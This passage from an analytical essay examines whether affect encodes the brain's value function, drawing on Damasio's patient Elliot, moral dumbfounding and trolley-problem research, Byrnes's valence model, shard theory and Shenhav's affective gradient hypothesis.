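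Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a case very like Elliot's in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage and became extremely bad at making decisions. He didn't name the patient, but several details match Damasio's account.

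| Sutskever's retelling | Damasio's account |
|---|---|
| A stroke or an accident | A tumour and the operation to remove it |
| No emotion at all | Greatly reduced emotion, with rare, brief anger |
| Normal results on tests | Average or superior results on intelligence tests |
| Hours spent choosing socks | An afternoon spent choosing how to sort documents |
| Very bad financial decisions | Lost all his savings in a business venture |

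When Patel asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning, Sutskever replied that it "should be some kind of a value function thing". His example was a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, without finishing the game, that something went wrong. On this view, emotion would likewise warn people early that a course of action is going badly.

Sutskever soon said, more cautiously, that the case may suggest the human value function "is modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution". This is a different claim, because if emotions adjust a value function, at least part of that function must be something other than emotion. A rat's need for salt, for example, changes how much a cue attracts it, but the rat stores what it has learned about the cue separately. Sotala's claim that affect "at least partially" encodes value is closer to Sutskever's first answer.

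A commentary published on the day of the interview raised the questions of whether the patient had really lost all emotion and whether the damage had also affected his thinking. If the patient was Elliot, he had not lost all emotion, since he still had occasional bursts of anger. Nobody can say with confidence whether the damage affected his thinking, because normal test scores don't rule out damage to other processes that people need for decisions. This uncertainty affects both of Sutskever's statements. Elliot would have decided badly whether his emotions were his value function, only adjusted it, or faded because the tumour had damaged it directly.

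## Moral judgement as a test of the thesis

Sotala explains moral judgement largely by affect, which is hard to reconcile with Elliot's normal reasoning about ethical dilemmas. Moral judgement is a fair test of the identification thesis because, according to Greene and Young (2020), none of the neural systems that shape moral thinking appears to be specific to morality, and the most central ones represent the value of actions and outcomes. If affect encodes value in general, it should also do so when people judge right and wrong.

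### Haidt's model and the story of Julie and Mark

In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) tells a story about Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on holiday in France who decide to have sex once to see what it is like. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that the siblings did wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding.

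In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick intuition produces the verdict. People reason later, when somebody asks for a justification, and they do it more like a lawyer defending a client than like a judge. The model is social because friends' verdicts influence people directly, and because arguments work mainly by triggering new intuitions in others. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict in private, but thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the first intuition is weak.

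Haidt and two colleagues had earlier asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their moral judgements better than their answers about whether it was harmful.

Sotala interprets a moral intuition as concept affect. If a person's concept of incest carries strong negative affect, hearing about Julie and Mark evokes that feeling, and the person condemns them. This account fits Haidt's model well, but partly by definition, since Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgement that includes a feeling of good or bad.

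The source of the affect is a bigger problem. Sotala suggests that it comes from the Westermarck effect, a hypothesized tendency to feel repelled by the idea of sex with one's siblings. But by Sotala's definition, values come from past rewards, and few people have any experience of incest to learn from. An evolved aversion could serve as a starting estimate of value, as sweetness does in Dayan's model, but the person would not have learned it.

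Sotala finds better examples in culture. In temples in Orissa, India, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, but only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with such rules need concepts that link each degree of purity to the right behaviour. Sotala suggests that these concepts make abstract ideas such as sacredness easier to learn.

### Do people really lack reasons?

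In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people do have reasons for condemning the siblings but that the interview discourages them from saying so. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

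In a second study, an interviewer insisted to the 21 students who disapproved of the act that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out such contradictions, most of these students said they had felt pressured, or thought they were required, to answer as if no harm were possible.

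In the third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their disapproval. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Only four of the 14 disapproved of the siblings, and after an interview only one still disapproved without a reason. Royzman and colleagues therefore estimate that true dumbfounding occurred in one person out of 53.

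That figure exaggerates the strength of their case, because it counts anyone with a reason as not dumbfounded, even if the reason had nothing to do with their verdict. It is better to compare disapproval rates, which were 29% among the 14 students without a reason and 82% among the other 39. Beliefs about harm and norms are clearly correlated with verdicts. But Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people also infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have felt revulsion first and then concluded that the siblings must have suffered.

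Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people may condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, a reason that the story can't rule out. People condemn a drunk driver for the same reason, even if the driver gets home without hurting anybody. In their test, the researchers changed the siblings to first cousins so that verdicts would vary more. Participants who read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as a pregnancy, rated its wrongness at 5.04 out of 7 on average. Those who read about three irrelevant alternatives, such as a trip to Switzerland, rated it at 4.57.

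The effect is small, but it is evidence of causation because the researchers decided who would read about the risks. The result doesn't rule out a role for feeling, since imagining a pregnancy may also make the story more unpleasant. In another experiment by Stanley and colleagues, disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness (0.80) than perceived risk did (0.61).

There is also evidence that verdicts don't depend on effortful reasoning. *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a study in which Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund gave some people a distracting mental task, which made more of them dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts. But people may already have a reason and need effort only to put it into words.

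The identification thesis depends less than it might seem on whether people condemn Julie and Mark because of risk or feeling. One lucky outcome should barely change a value estimate, just as the walker would still feel uneasy about the street on a day when the dog was away. If revulsion at incest summarized an expectation that sex between siblings ends badly, people would react to the story much as they do. But this explanation requires the revulsion to come from information about consequences, and the Westermarck effect suggests that it may not.

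### Stored values for acts

Philosophers devised two cases that separate feelings about an act from concern for its outcome. In both, a runaway trolley is heading towards five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Either act kills one person and saves five, but most people approve of flipping the switch, while about 90% think pushing the man is wrong.

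In Joshua Greene's influential explanation, pushing someone provokes an emotional reaction, whereas reasoning favours saving more lives. Cushman (2013) objects that knowing five is more than one would not alone move anyone to act, so concern for the five workers must involve affect too. Cushman instead distinguishes between valuing acts and valuing outcomes.

Model-free learning assigns values to acts. Pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment, so the act has a negative stored value, even when a push would save five people. Flipping a switch has no such history. Model-based reasoning assigns values to outcomes, and it gives a higher value to saving the five in both cases. The two valuations therefore conflict in the footbridge case but not in the switch case.

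In one experiment Cushman cites, people performed pretend acts of violence, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same. They expected no harm, so the act itself seems to have caused the reaction. This is similar to the habitual lever pressing of Adams's rats.

Cushman also describes a study that asked people how upset they would feel in various situations. Those who said they would be more upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Their answers about seeing a football player break a leg predicted these judgements weakly or not at all.

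In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) proposes a similar account with a third, Pavlovian system, which produces reflexes, including a tendency to hold back from acting when something bad seems likely. Each of the three systems "votes" for an action, and the person's choice depends on the total.

The Pavlovian system can also make people stop thinking ahead when they reach something unpleasant, which Crockett calls pruning. This could explain why people distinguish between killing as a means and killing as a side effect. Suppose the bystander can drop the large man through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley but better than pushing him. When the trolley is diverted, the one death is separate from the rescue, so a person can ignore it and still count the five lives. In the trapdoor case, the man's death saves the five, so a person who stops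 thinking ahead at his death doesn't get as far as considering the rescue.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Saving five people is worth +5 and killing one is worth −1, compared with doing nothing. Pruning halves the weight of a death and of everything that depends on it. Pushing someone has a stored value of −4. For simplicity, the table leaves out the reflex's own bias against acting.

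| | Side track | Trapdoor | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes without pruning | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Outcomes with pruning | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| Stored value of the act | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2 | −2 |

The totals put the three cases in the right order, but other numbers could produce almost any order. A proper test would need an independent measure of each person's stored values, or at least of the experiences that produced them.

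Even if these accounts are right, they don't require felt pleasantness. Cushman uses "affect" and "value representation" almost interchangeably in the main text, but warns in a note that emotion, affect and value representations are not the same. He also suggests there that the reactions psychologists have called emotional are better described as negative values. On that reading, the theory requires stored values but leaves open whether anyone feels them.

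### Ayars on aversion and rules

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that finding an act aversive is different from thinking it wrong. In one of Ayars's examples, an armed robber threatens Sam in Sam's favourite coffee shop. Model-free learning could make Sam hate going to coffee shops, but Sam would not think it wrong for other people to drink coffee there. Similarly, the people who fired the fake gun found it unpleasant but surely didn't think it immoral.

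Ayars suggests that the missing factor is a rule against intentionally harming others. On this account, people condemn pushing the man because they recognize that it breaks the rule. In support, Ayars cites a finding by Greene and colleagues that bodily force makes people judge an act more harshly only when the harm is intentional.

Cushman had partly anticipated this objection. Model-free learning can attach value to mental acts as well as physical ones, including applying a rule. Someone who has learned that applying the rule "don't lie" brings rewards may therefore apply it without considering the consequences. This explains why people follow rules, but not why they think that breaking one is wrong rather than merely unwise.

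Ayars offers a compromise in which people judge an act to be wrong when they see that it breaks a rule and also feel an aversion to it. Stored values would still matter, but the theory would no longer explain such judgements without assuming that people have moral rules in their heads, which was much of its appeal.

There is some evidence that thinking helps people apply moral norms. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports that, in three experiments with 917 people in total, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than those who relied on intuition. If norms influenced people only through an immediate aversion, thinking about reasons should not have had this effect.

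Ayars also doubts that experience shapes moral judgement as the theory predicts. Boys generally use and see more violence than girls, so the two sexes should judge the footbridge case differently. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person, and children as young as three already condemn pushing the man. Crockett's account partly answers this objection, because people can also learn stored values by observing, being warned or imagining what would happen. Ayars adds that a small amount of experience may be enough. But if almost any childhood produces the same aversion, researchers can no longer test the theory by comparing people with different experiences.

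Cushman also has trouble with the difference between means and side effects, which he explains by the bad results that usually follow when someone adopts the goal of harming a person. Ayars replies that a bystander who flips the switch also knowingly harms someone. Children get into trouble for harm they foresee as well as harm they intend, for instance if they grab something from a shelf knowing that other things will fall and break. Crockett's explanation avoids this problem because pruning doesn't depend on which acts have led to punishment.

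Ayars's main objection is less damaging to the identification thesis than to Cushman's theory, because a value function doesn't have to distinguish wrong from unpleasant. But Sotala's definition counts every concept with affect as a value, so Sam's dislike of coffee shops and horror of killing would differ only in strength, and something besides affect has to make the horror moral.

### Changing the feeling and watching the verdict

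If feelings cause moral verdicts, then changing someone's feelings should change their verdicts. Psychologists have tested this by inducing disgust unrelated to the act being judged, for example by exposing people to a foul smell while they judge a story. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such experiments and found that disgust made verdicts harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations on average. The effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

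This is good evidence against the idea that any bad feeling makes people more judgemental. But disgust at a bad smell is more like a passing mood than concept affect. Someone who blames their disgust on the smell has no reason to hold it against Julie and Mark.

Brain damage can reduce people's emotional response to the act itself. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region most damaged in Elliot's case. The patients were more willing than healthy people or patients with other brain damage to approve of directly harming one person to save several. Philosophers call such verdicts utilitarian because they aim at the greatest total welfare. The patients judged normally when the dilemma involved no direct harm or the harm served a selfish purpose.

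Sotala concedes that the framework would not have predicted that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgements. Suppose affect encodes all of a person's values, saving the five is worth a net +4, and the act of pushing is worth −6. The total is −2, so the person refuses to push. If brain damage halves all affect, the values become +2 and −3, and the total is −1, so the person still leans against pushing, but less firmly. That could explain some of the patients' extra approval, but their other verdicts should then have become less firm too, and those were normal.

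The damage therefore seems to have weakened the aversion to harmful acts more than the concern for outcomes. Crockett suggests the damaged region helps combine stored values with model-based ones, so damage there would keep the stored aversion to pushing from influencing the verdict. Using drugs to raise people's levels of serotonin, a brain chemical involved in learning to avoid harm, shifted verdicts the other way, making people less willing to sacrifice one person for several.

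These findings are better evidence of causation than the disgust experiments, but it is unclear whether feeling is the cause, because the patients, like Elliot, may have lost both the stored value of the act and the feeling about it. The patients also still show some emotion. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that people with this damage were more likely than others to reject an unfair share of money, apparently out of anger, even though rejecting it left them with nothing.

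If the patients' concern for the five workers involved no feeling, affect could not be the whole of the value function. But Cushman's account also allows that concern for outcomes has its own affective force, which the brain damage spared. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how the patients felt about the five deaths as well as how they felt about pushing.

### Railton's case for intelligent feelings

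Both Haidt and Greene contrast a fast, emotional response with slower reasoning. In 2014, the philosopher Peter Railton argued that this contrast is misleading because the affective system is a sophisticated learning system. He draws on research in animals and people suggesting that it estimates from experience how good and how risky options are, and adjusts these estimates as conditions change. An intuition can therefore reflect more evidence than a person can put into words, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why.

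On this view, a person who can't justify a verdict may still have good grounds for it. Railton compares Julie and Mark to siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and survive. It would be reasonable to condemn the roulette players even though nobody was hurt. Stanley and colleagues later tested this idea about risk, but Railton also argues that a feeling can register the risk without conscious reasoning.

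Railton also questions whether the aversion to pushing is a habit that ignores circumstances. In informal polls, Railton's students tended to disapprove of beckoning a man into the trolley's path, although this involves no force. They tended to approve of pushing a man onto a suicide bomber to save the other passengers on a bus. If pushing simply had a fixed negative value, we would expect the opposite pattern. The students' intuitions seemed to depend on the whole situation, perhaps including what the act would reveal about the person doing it.

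If Railton is right, affect can use knowledge of what leads to what to evaluate a new situation, as well as storing the average result of past acts. The salt-deprived rats' response to the lever is an example. This ability would make affect a better candidate for the brain's value function than Cushman's theory suggests. But Railton's affective system includes evaluations that people don't consciously feel, so evidence that this system tracks value doesn't yet show that felt pleasantness does.

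A system that learns from experience also depends on the quality of that experience. Someone who grows up among people who despise a minority may learn to feel uneasy around its members, and the feeling will accurately reflect what those people taught. Even sound experience may not cover every case. People learn what usually happens when one person pushes another, but hardly anyone has seen a push save five lives.

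## Byrnes's valence signal: motivation instead of pleasure

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates evaluation from pleasure more sharply than Railton does. His Valence series, five blog posts from December 2023, describes a brain signal that guides choice by making thoughts motivating or demotivating. Pleasure helps train this signal but is separate from it. Byrnes argues mostly from everyday examples rather than experiments.

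### One number for every thought

*[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (Byrnes, 2023) begins with someone who thinks of opening a window and then either does it or doesn't. Byrnes attributes the difference to two parts of the brain. One, the Thought Generator, produces thoughts, which can include what a person is seeing, remembering or planning. The other gives the current thought a single number. If the number is very positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and the person probably carries out any movement it includes. If the number is very negative, the brain drops the thought and replaces it with another chosen partly at random.

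Byrnes calls this number valence. He means how motivating a thought is, not how pleasant, so "motivational valence" is a clearer name. A thought can have negative motivational valence without being unpleasant. For example, someone solving an equation might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and try something else without feeling bad.

Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive motivational valence. If someone does a chore they dread, something about it must have motivated them, perhaps the prospect of getting it over with. This looks circular, because the signal is inferred from the action it is meant to explain. Byrnes replies that a critic can deny that the brain has such a signal. The substantive claim is that one signal, carried by real neurons, combines the work of many brain systems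 and determines whether a thought stays.

That claim could be false, and Byrnes offers some hypotheses in the series that would help test it. He expects that lowering the motivational valence of every thought would cause symptoms much like depression, and that raising it would cause symptoms much like mania. He also regards motivational valence as basically the same as incentive salience, the technical name for Berridge's "wanting". Berridge's experiments are therefore the best evidence for the signal, although they show what attracts rats rather than what keeps a thought in a person's mind.

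### Part reward, part value

Byrnes describes the signal as a "funny mixture of value function (a.k.a. 'critic') and reward function". It resembles reward because genetically specified circuits, which he calls innate drives, can set it directly. Pain makes it negative, and eating when hungry makes it positive. It resembles a value function because it can reflect what will happen later. For example, a hungry person finds the thought of walking to get sweets motivating even if the walk isn't enjoyable.

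According to *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023), the brain learns to guess a thought's valence from the valence that similar thoughts had in the past. Sometimes an innate drive overrides this guess. Otherwise, the guess becomes the thought's actual motivational valence.

In an appendix to the series, Byrnes adds that there are degrees of override. The actual number is a weighted average of the pleasure or displeasure that the innate circuits are producing, H, and the learned guess, V:

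motivational valence = kH + (1 − k)V

When k is 1, pleasure alone sets the signal, and the guess moves towards the level of pleasure. When k is 0, the guess stands. If thought X then gives way to thought Y, the guess for X moves towards the guess for Y:

V(X) ← V(X) + α[V(Y) − V(X)]

This is the walker's temporal-difference rule with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. X and Y can be places or events, but they can also be two thoughts that occur to someone lying in bed.

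Byrnes gives the example of someone with mixed feelings about the gym, who alternates between thinking of a New Year's resolution and thinking of how cold and loud the gym is. Suppose these thoughts start with values of +6 and −2, and the learning rate is 0.5. When the first thought leads to the second, the first thought's value falls to 2. When the second leads back to the first, the second thought's value rises to 0. After another round, the values are 1 and 0.5. The gym now seems less bad and the resolution less inspiring, even though the person hasn't gone to the gym.

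Learning from successive thoughts could explain Walther's experiment with paired faces, which the walker's rule could not explain. Seeing one face would have to remind people of the face it had been paired with, and the first face would then take on some of the second's negative value. Byrnes doesn't discuss the experiment.

### How pleasure trains the signal

During a massage, pleasure largely sets the motivational valence of the person's thoughts, which are mostly about the massage. Suppose the pleasure is worth 8, the learning rate is 0.5, k is 1 and the learned guess starts at 0. The guess rises to 4, then 6, then 7. A week later, the person wonders whether to book another massage. This thought has much in common with the experience of having one, so it takes on some of the learned value, which may motivate the person to book even though the original pleasure has long since ended.

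The signal can be positive while pleasure is negative, as in Byrnes's example of a cold person going upstairs to get a sweater. Climbing the stairs is slightly unpleasant, but the person is thinking "I'm getting a sweater", which includes the warmth to come. If pleasure is −2, the guess is +6 and k is 0.25, the motivational valence is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 6 = 4, so the person keeps climbing.

Sotala set aside "wanting" without "liking" partly because it resembles compulsion. But fetching a sweater is sensible planning even though it may bring no pleasure, so a lack of pleasure is a poor sign of compulsion. Sotala could reply that the person likes the idea of being warm. That seems right, but the pleasant feeling is then attached to only one part of the plan, while the decision depends on the whole plan.

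Byrnes's learning rule also prevents a pleasant thought from raising its own value without limit, a problem that Sotala's account leaves open. When someone fondly remembers a massage and then thinks about the laundry, the memory loses value because the next thought is worth less. Byrnes therefore expects the memory to become less motivating if the person returns to it too often.

Whether the feeling drives choice or only reflects a value is a separate question. In Byrnes's model, people feel a copy of the signal that keeps or drops thoughts. The copy goes to the Thought Generator, where it works like a sensation, and people can learn to predict it as they predict sights and sounds. They can also imagine a feeling they don't have. For example, someone who says "I would be so incredibly angry" about an imagined event may be only slightly angry at the time.

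The felt copy is thus a readout, while the control signal acts directly on thought. The feeling can still influence choice indirectly, because an imagined or noticed feeling becomes part of the current thought and can change its motivational valence. Similarly, a driver who reads the fuel gauge may decide to stop for petrol.

### Pleasures that depend on learning

Byrnes attributes pleasure to inborn circuits, but readers often objected that they also enjoy discoveries and close friendships. Genes can't contain a description of an email from a friend or the successful end of a research project, so one reader asked how an inborn circuit could recognize either.

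Byrnes answers that innate drives can respond to thoughts as well as to outside events. Researchers have built learning programs with a curiosity reward that depends on what the program has already learned. He suggests that, similarly, a person lying in bed can think of evidence that other people like them and find the thought rewarding because of an innate social drive.

This still left open how the circuit detects such a thought. In April 2026, Byrnes clarified that the circuits are inborn but some of their inputs are learned. Other parts of the brain learn to predict reactions such as disgust or arousal from what a person is thinking, and these predictions feed into the inborn circuits. A friend's email could therefore give pleasure if the reader has learned to connect the sender with being liked and an inborn circuit responds to that prediction. The salt-deprived rats' response to the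 lever could be a simpler case of the same process.

The clarification makes the objection much less serious, but it doesn't identify the circuits, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how most human social instincts work. He also thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that he would find his account of pleasure wrong in an important way within a year or two.

It also brings Byrnes closer to Sotala than the contrast between motivation and pleasure suggests. Pleasure at seeing a friend's name is a learned feeling about a particular person, so it is a form of concept affect. In Byrnes's model, however, this pleasure trains the value function instead of storing it.

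### Adding up the parts of a thought

People constantly have thoughts they have never had before, so the brain needs a way to evaluate new combinations. Byrnes proposes that motivational valence is roughly a weighted sum over the parts of a thought:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the values of the parts, and each weight w depends on how the person is thinking about them. If someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the parts include that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed. The Atari-playing network calculated its action values in a similar way.

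On this account, a concept's motivational valence is a learned rule of thumb. If "capitalism" has a positive valence for someone, plans and imagined futures that involve capitalism become somewhat more attractive to them. The valence isn't a judgement about any particular plan or future, because the word alone doesn't specify one. Byrnes likes the concept of capitalism and a friend of his strongly dislikes it, but they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. The two disagreements mostly cancel out, so they tend to agree about specific economic policies.

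A survey that scored only their feelings about the word would wrongly predict that they support different policies. Word-association scores for nuclear power could mislead in the same way, since a person's feeling about "nuclear power" is only one influence on their opinion of a particular reactor. That would help explain why such scores predict support imperfectly.

Byrnes thinks broad concepts are especially likely to mislead. "Religion" covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed souvenir from the Vatican gift shop, so someone with a strong feeling about all of it will probably misjudge some cases. People may also redefine the concept to protect the feeling, for example by saying that a bad religious practice isn't really religion. Sotala expects concepts to form around reward, but Byrnes regards such redefinition as harmful to clear thinking. In Byrnes's model, the Thought Generator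 learns about the world mainly by predicting sensory input, and values attach to the resulting concepts.

### Why fighting an enemy can be attractive

People who hate an enemy more are usually more eager to fight, but the weighted sum implies the opposite. A thought about fighting an enemy includes the enemy, so lowering the enemy's value also lowers the value of the thought. Suppose "fighting" is worth 0, the enemy is worth −4 and each has a weight of 0.5. The thought is then worth −2. If greater hatred lowers the enemy's value to −8, the thought's value falls to −4.

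Byrnes originally replied that the enemy "as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with a positive value, while the plain concept of the enemy has a negative one. He declined to give details because he thought they would do much more to help people build artificial general intelligence than to help make it safe.

One reader objected that this reply was designed to fit the counterexample. The objection is a good one, because a weighted sum can fit any pattern of values if every awkward combination can have its own concept. At the extreme, the sum becomes a table with one entry for each combination, which can't evaluate any combination it doesn't list.

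Byrnes rewrote the reply in June 2026. He now says that only the learned guess is roughly a sum, and that the actual motivational valence can differ when an innate drive overrides it. On this view, an inborn social drive makes the thought of an enemy's defeat enjoyable. Someone who looks forward to avoiding traffic, by contrast, is probably picturing clear roads, which are attractive anyway. Or they may alternate between thinking of the traffic and of its absence, and feel relief each time they remember that they will miss it. Byrnes is still unsure of the details.

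The new reply is better because researchers could look for the drives independently, but it doesn't fully replace the old one. The learned guess follows the actual valence, so after enough satisfying thoughts of fighting the enemy, the guess should become positive too. A sum could achieve this by raising the value of "fighting", but then fighting a friend would also become more attractive. To avoid that, the brain needs something like a separate concept of fighting this enemy. Byrnes doesn't give a rule for how the brain decides which combinations get their own concepts.

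### Desires and professed values

Byrnes applies the model to a smoker who wants to quit and thinks "maybe I'll go smoke right now." If the smoker focuses on the expected sensations, the thought's motivational valence is positive and they smoke. If they instead picture themselves from the outside, as someone giving in to an addiction, the valence is negative and they don't.

A shift in attention can change the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose the sensations are worth +6 and being a smoker is worth −4. With weights of 0.8 on the sensations and 0.2 on being a smoker, the total is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. With the weights reversed, it is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. The same person can therefore smoke at one moment and refuse at another, even though the underlying values haven't changed.

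Byrnes says he would discover a person's values by asking them and writing down the answer. Saying "I'm going to quit" or "I care about my family" is itself an action, and someone about to say it thinks mainly of the words and how the listener will take them. Whether they say it therefore depends heavily on what kind of person they want to be or appear to be. When they later have to refuse a cigarette, sensations matter much more. So even sincerely professed values can have little influence on what a person does.

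Byrnes still thinks professed values have consequences. Someone who values being a good friend but neglects their friends will feel bad about it, deny it, make excuses or avoid the question. If they do none of these things, he concludes that they don't really hold the value.

Values in this sense may help with Ayars's objection that finding an act unpleasant is different from thinking it wrong. Byrnes suggests that people tend to call something moral when they like being inclined towards it and other people approve. Sam can dislike coffee shops without meeting either condition. But Byrnes notes that a gangster may take pride in being immoral, so this describes how people usually use the word "moral" and doesn't define it.

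### Byrnes and Sotala compared

Byrnes and Sotala agree that reward gives concepts their positive or negative character, and that people use this character to evaluate new situations. Their main differences are these:

| | Sotala | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| What the brain evaluates | Concepts | Whole thoughts, partly through the concepts in them |
| Role of pleasure | Encodes at least part of the value function | Trains the value function |
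| How concepts form | Around reward | Mainly through prediction |
| Where values begin | Physical rewards, emotions and moral intuitions | Innate drives, including social ones |
| Inner conflict | Only partly explained | Different thoughts about the same act have different values |
| A person's values | Any concept can be one | What the person sincerely says they are |

Byrnes has the better explanation of inner conflict. Sotala suggests adding separate mental modules to explain it, but Byrnes needs only one motivational signal, which changes as an addict thinks about the drug in different ways. However, much of this explanation depends on attention. Predicting whether a smoker will light a cigarette tonight requires knowing which thoughts will come to mind, and that is partly random in the model.

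Byrnes's signal also meets the requirement that a value function help cause choices, though by definition. But the signal is harder to observe than a feeling. People can say how pleasant an idea seems, but in Byrnes's model their answer is another action with its own motivations, so it may not reveal the valence that guided their choice.

### Shard theory

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which draws heavily on Byrnes's earlier ideas about the brain. They define human values as influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or telling a joke. This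 produces a shard that influences the person towards friendship, but only in some situations.

Reward therefore has a different effect in each of the three accounts. In Sotala's account, it gives a concept a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. In Byrnes's, it trains the number that the brain assigns to thoughts. In shard theory, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, much as an actor–critic learner strengthens successful actions. A shard doesn't have to contain an estimate of future reward or involve any feeling.

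Shards can be very narrow. In one example, someone tests positive for Covid, has to isolate alone and becomes reluctant to take another test. Shard theory counts this reluctance as a value, whereas Byrnes would count it as one only if the person professed it. Shard theory's emphasis on context also produces predictions. In famous experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, which the theory explains by earlier rewards for deferring to such figures. Finding that people became equally obedient around chihuahuas would count against the theory.

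In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) accepts that this emphasis resembles conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, someone who discovers that a friend has been lying to them for years is likely to change their attitude to the friend at work, at parties and on the phone before they have had a bad experience in each place. Byrnes's model explains this more easily, because any plan that includes the friend now includes the thought of the lies.

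## Affect as the only value: Shenhav's hypothesis and Carruthers's account

In Byrnes's model, pleasure trains the signal that guides choice but is not that signal. The psychologist Amitai Shenhav argues, by contrast, that affect is the only form of value that drives action. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives affect nearly as large a role in intuitive choice, but thinks that people can also acquire goals without it, which would mean that the brain stores some values in a form people don't feel.

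### Acting on expected feelings

Shenhav (2024), in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, claims that every situation a person brings to mind evokes some affect, whether the person is living through it, remembering it or imagining it. This holds whether they think of dinner on purpose or because they pass a restaurant's poster. Several situations can evoke affect at once. More vivid situations have a stronger effect, and outcomes that seem unlikely or distant have a weaker one.

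A person's actions can make some of these situations more likely and others less likely. According to the hypothesis, people adjust what they do to move towards states they expect to feel better and away from states they expect to feel worse. The hypothesis covers impulsive and planned behaviour, but not habits that run without evaluation.

Shenhav's main example is someone writing a grant application near a deadline. The thought of missing the deadline is vivid and unpleasant. Winning the grant would feel wonderful, but it is remote and uncertain. Meanwhile, an e-mail has arrived, and reading it would end the uncertainty about what it contains.

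The table uses invented numbers to show how these feelings could guide the writer. Each entry in the last two columns is the feeling times its vividness times how much the action changes the outcome's probability. For example, writing lowers the probability of missing the deadline by 0.2, which contributes −10 × 0.9 × −0.2 = 1.8.

| Outcome | Feeling | Vividness | Keep writing | Read the e-mail |
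|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the deadline | −10 | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Winning the grant | +20 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Knowing what the e-mail contains | +2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The writer keeps writing. A month earlier, the deadline might have had a vividness of only 0.2. Writing would then score 0.5 and the e-mail 0.8, so the writer would read the e-mail, even though missing the deadline would feel just as bad when it happened.

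Shenhav doesn't give a formula like this, and he suggests that the brain may not need to add feelings together, because each could act directly on the behaviour it concerns. Affect would then not be a value function in the strict sense, because it would never provide a single number for a situation. But in a talk in March 2026, he described one value code common to everything a person values, according to the organiser's report, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026).

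The example doesn't include a goal of finishing the application. Shenhav thinks psychologists can explain how people pursue a goal but not why they have that goal rather than another. The problem is easy to miss in experiments because the researcher tells participants what to do. On his account, participants do the task because pressing buttons at random or leaving would feel bad. He thinks what we call a goal is just the overall direction in which such feelings push someone.

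At the talk, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether this was reinforcement learning with affect as the quantity to maximize. Shenhav partly agreed, but said the main difference was that reinforcement learning usually assumes fixed goals and action values worked out in advance, whereas he thinks people look a short way ahead and evaluate the few outcomes they have in mind. In the terms used here, that is a form of model-based valuation in which affect supplies the values.

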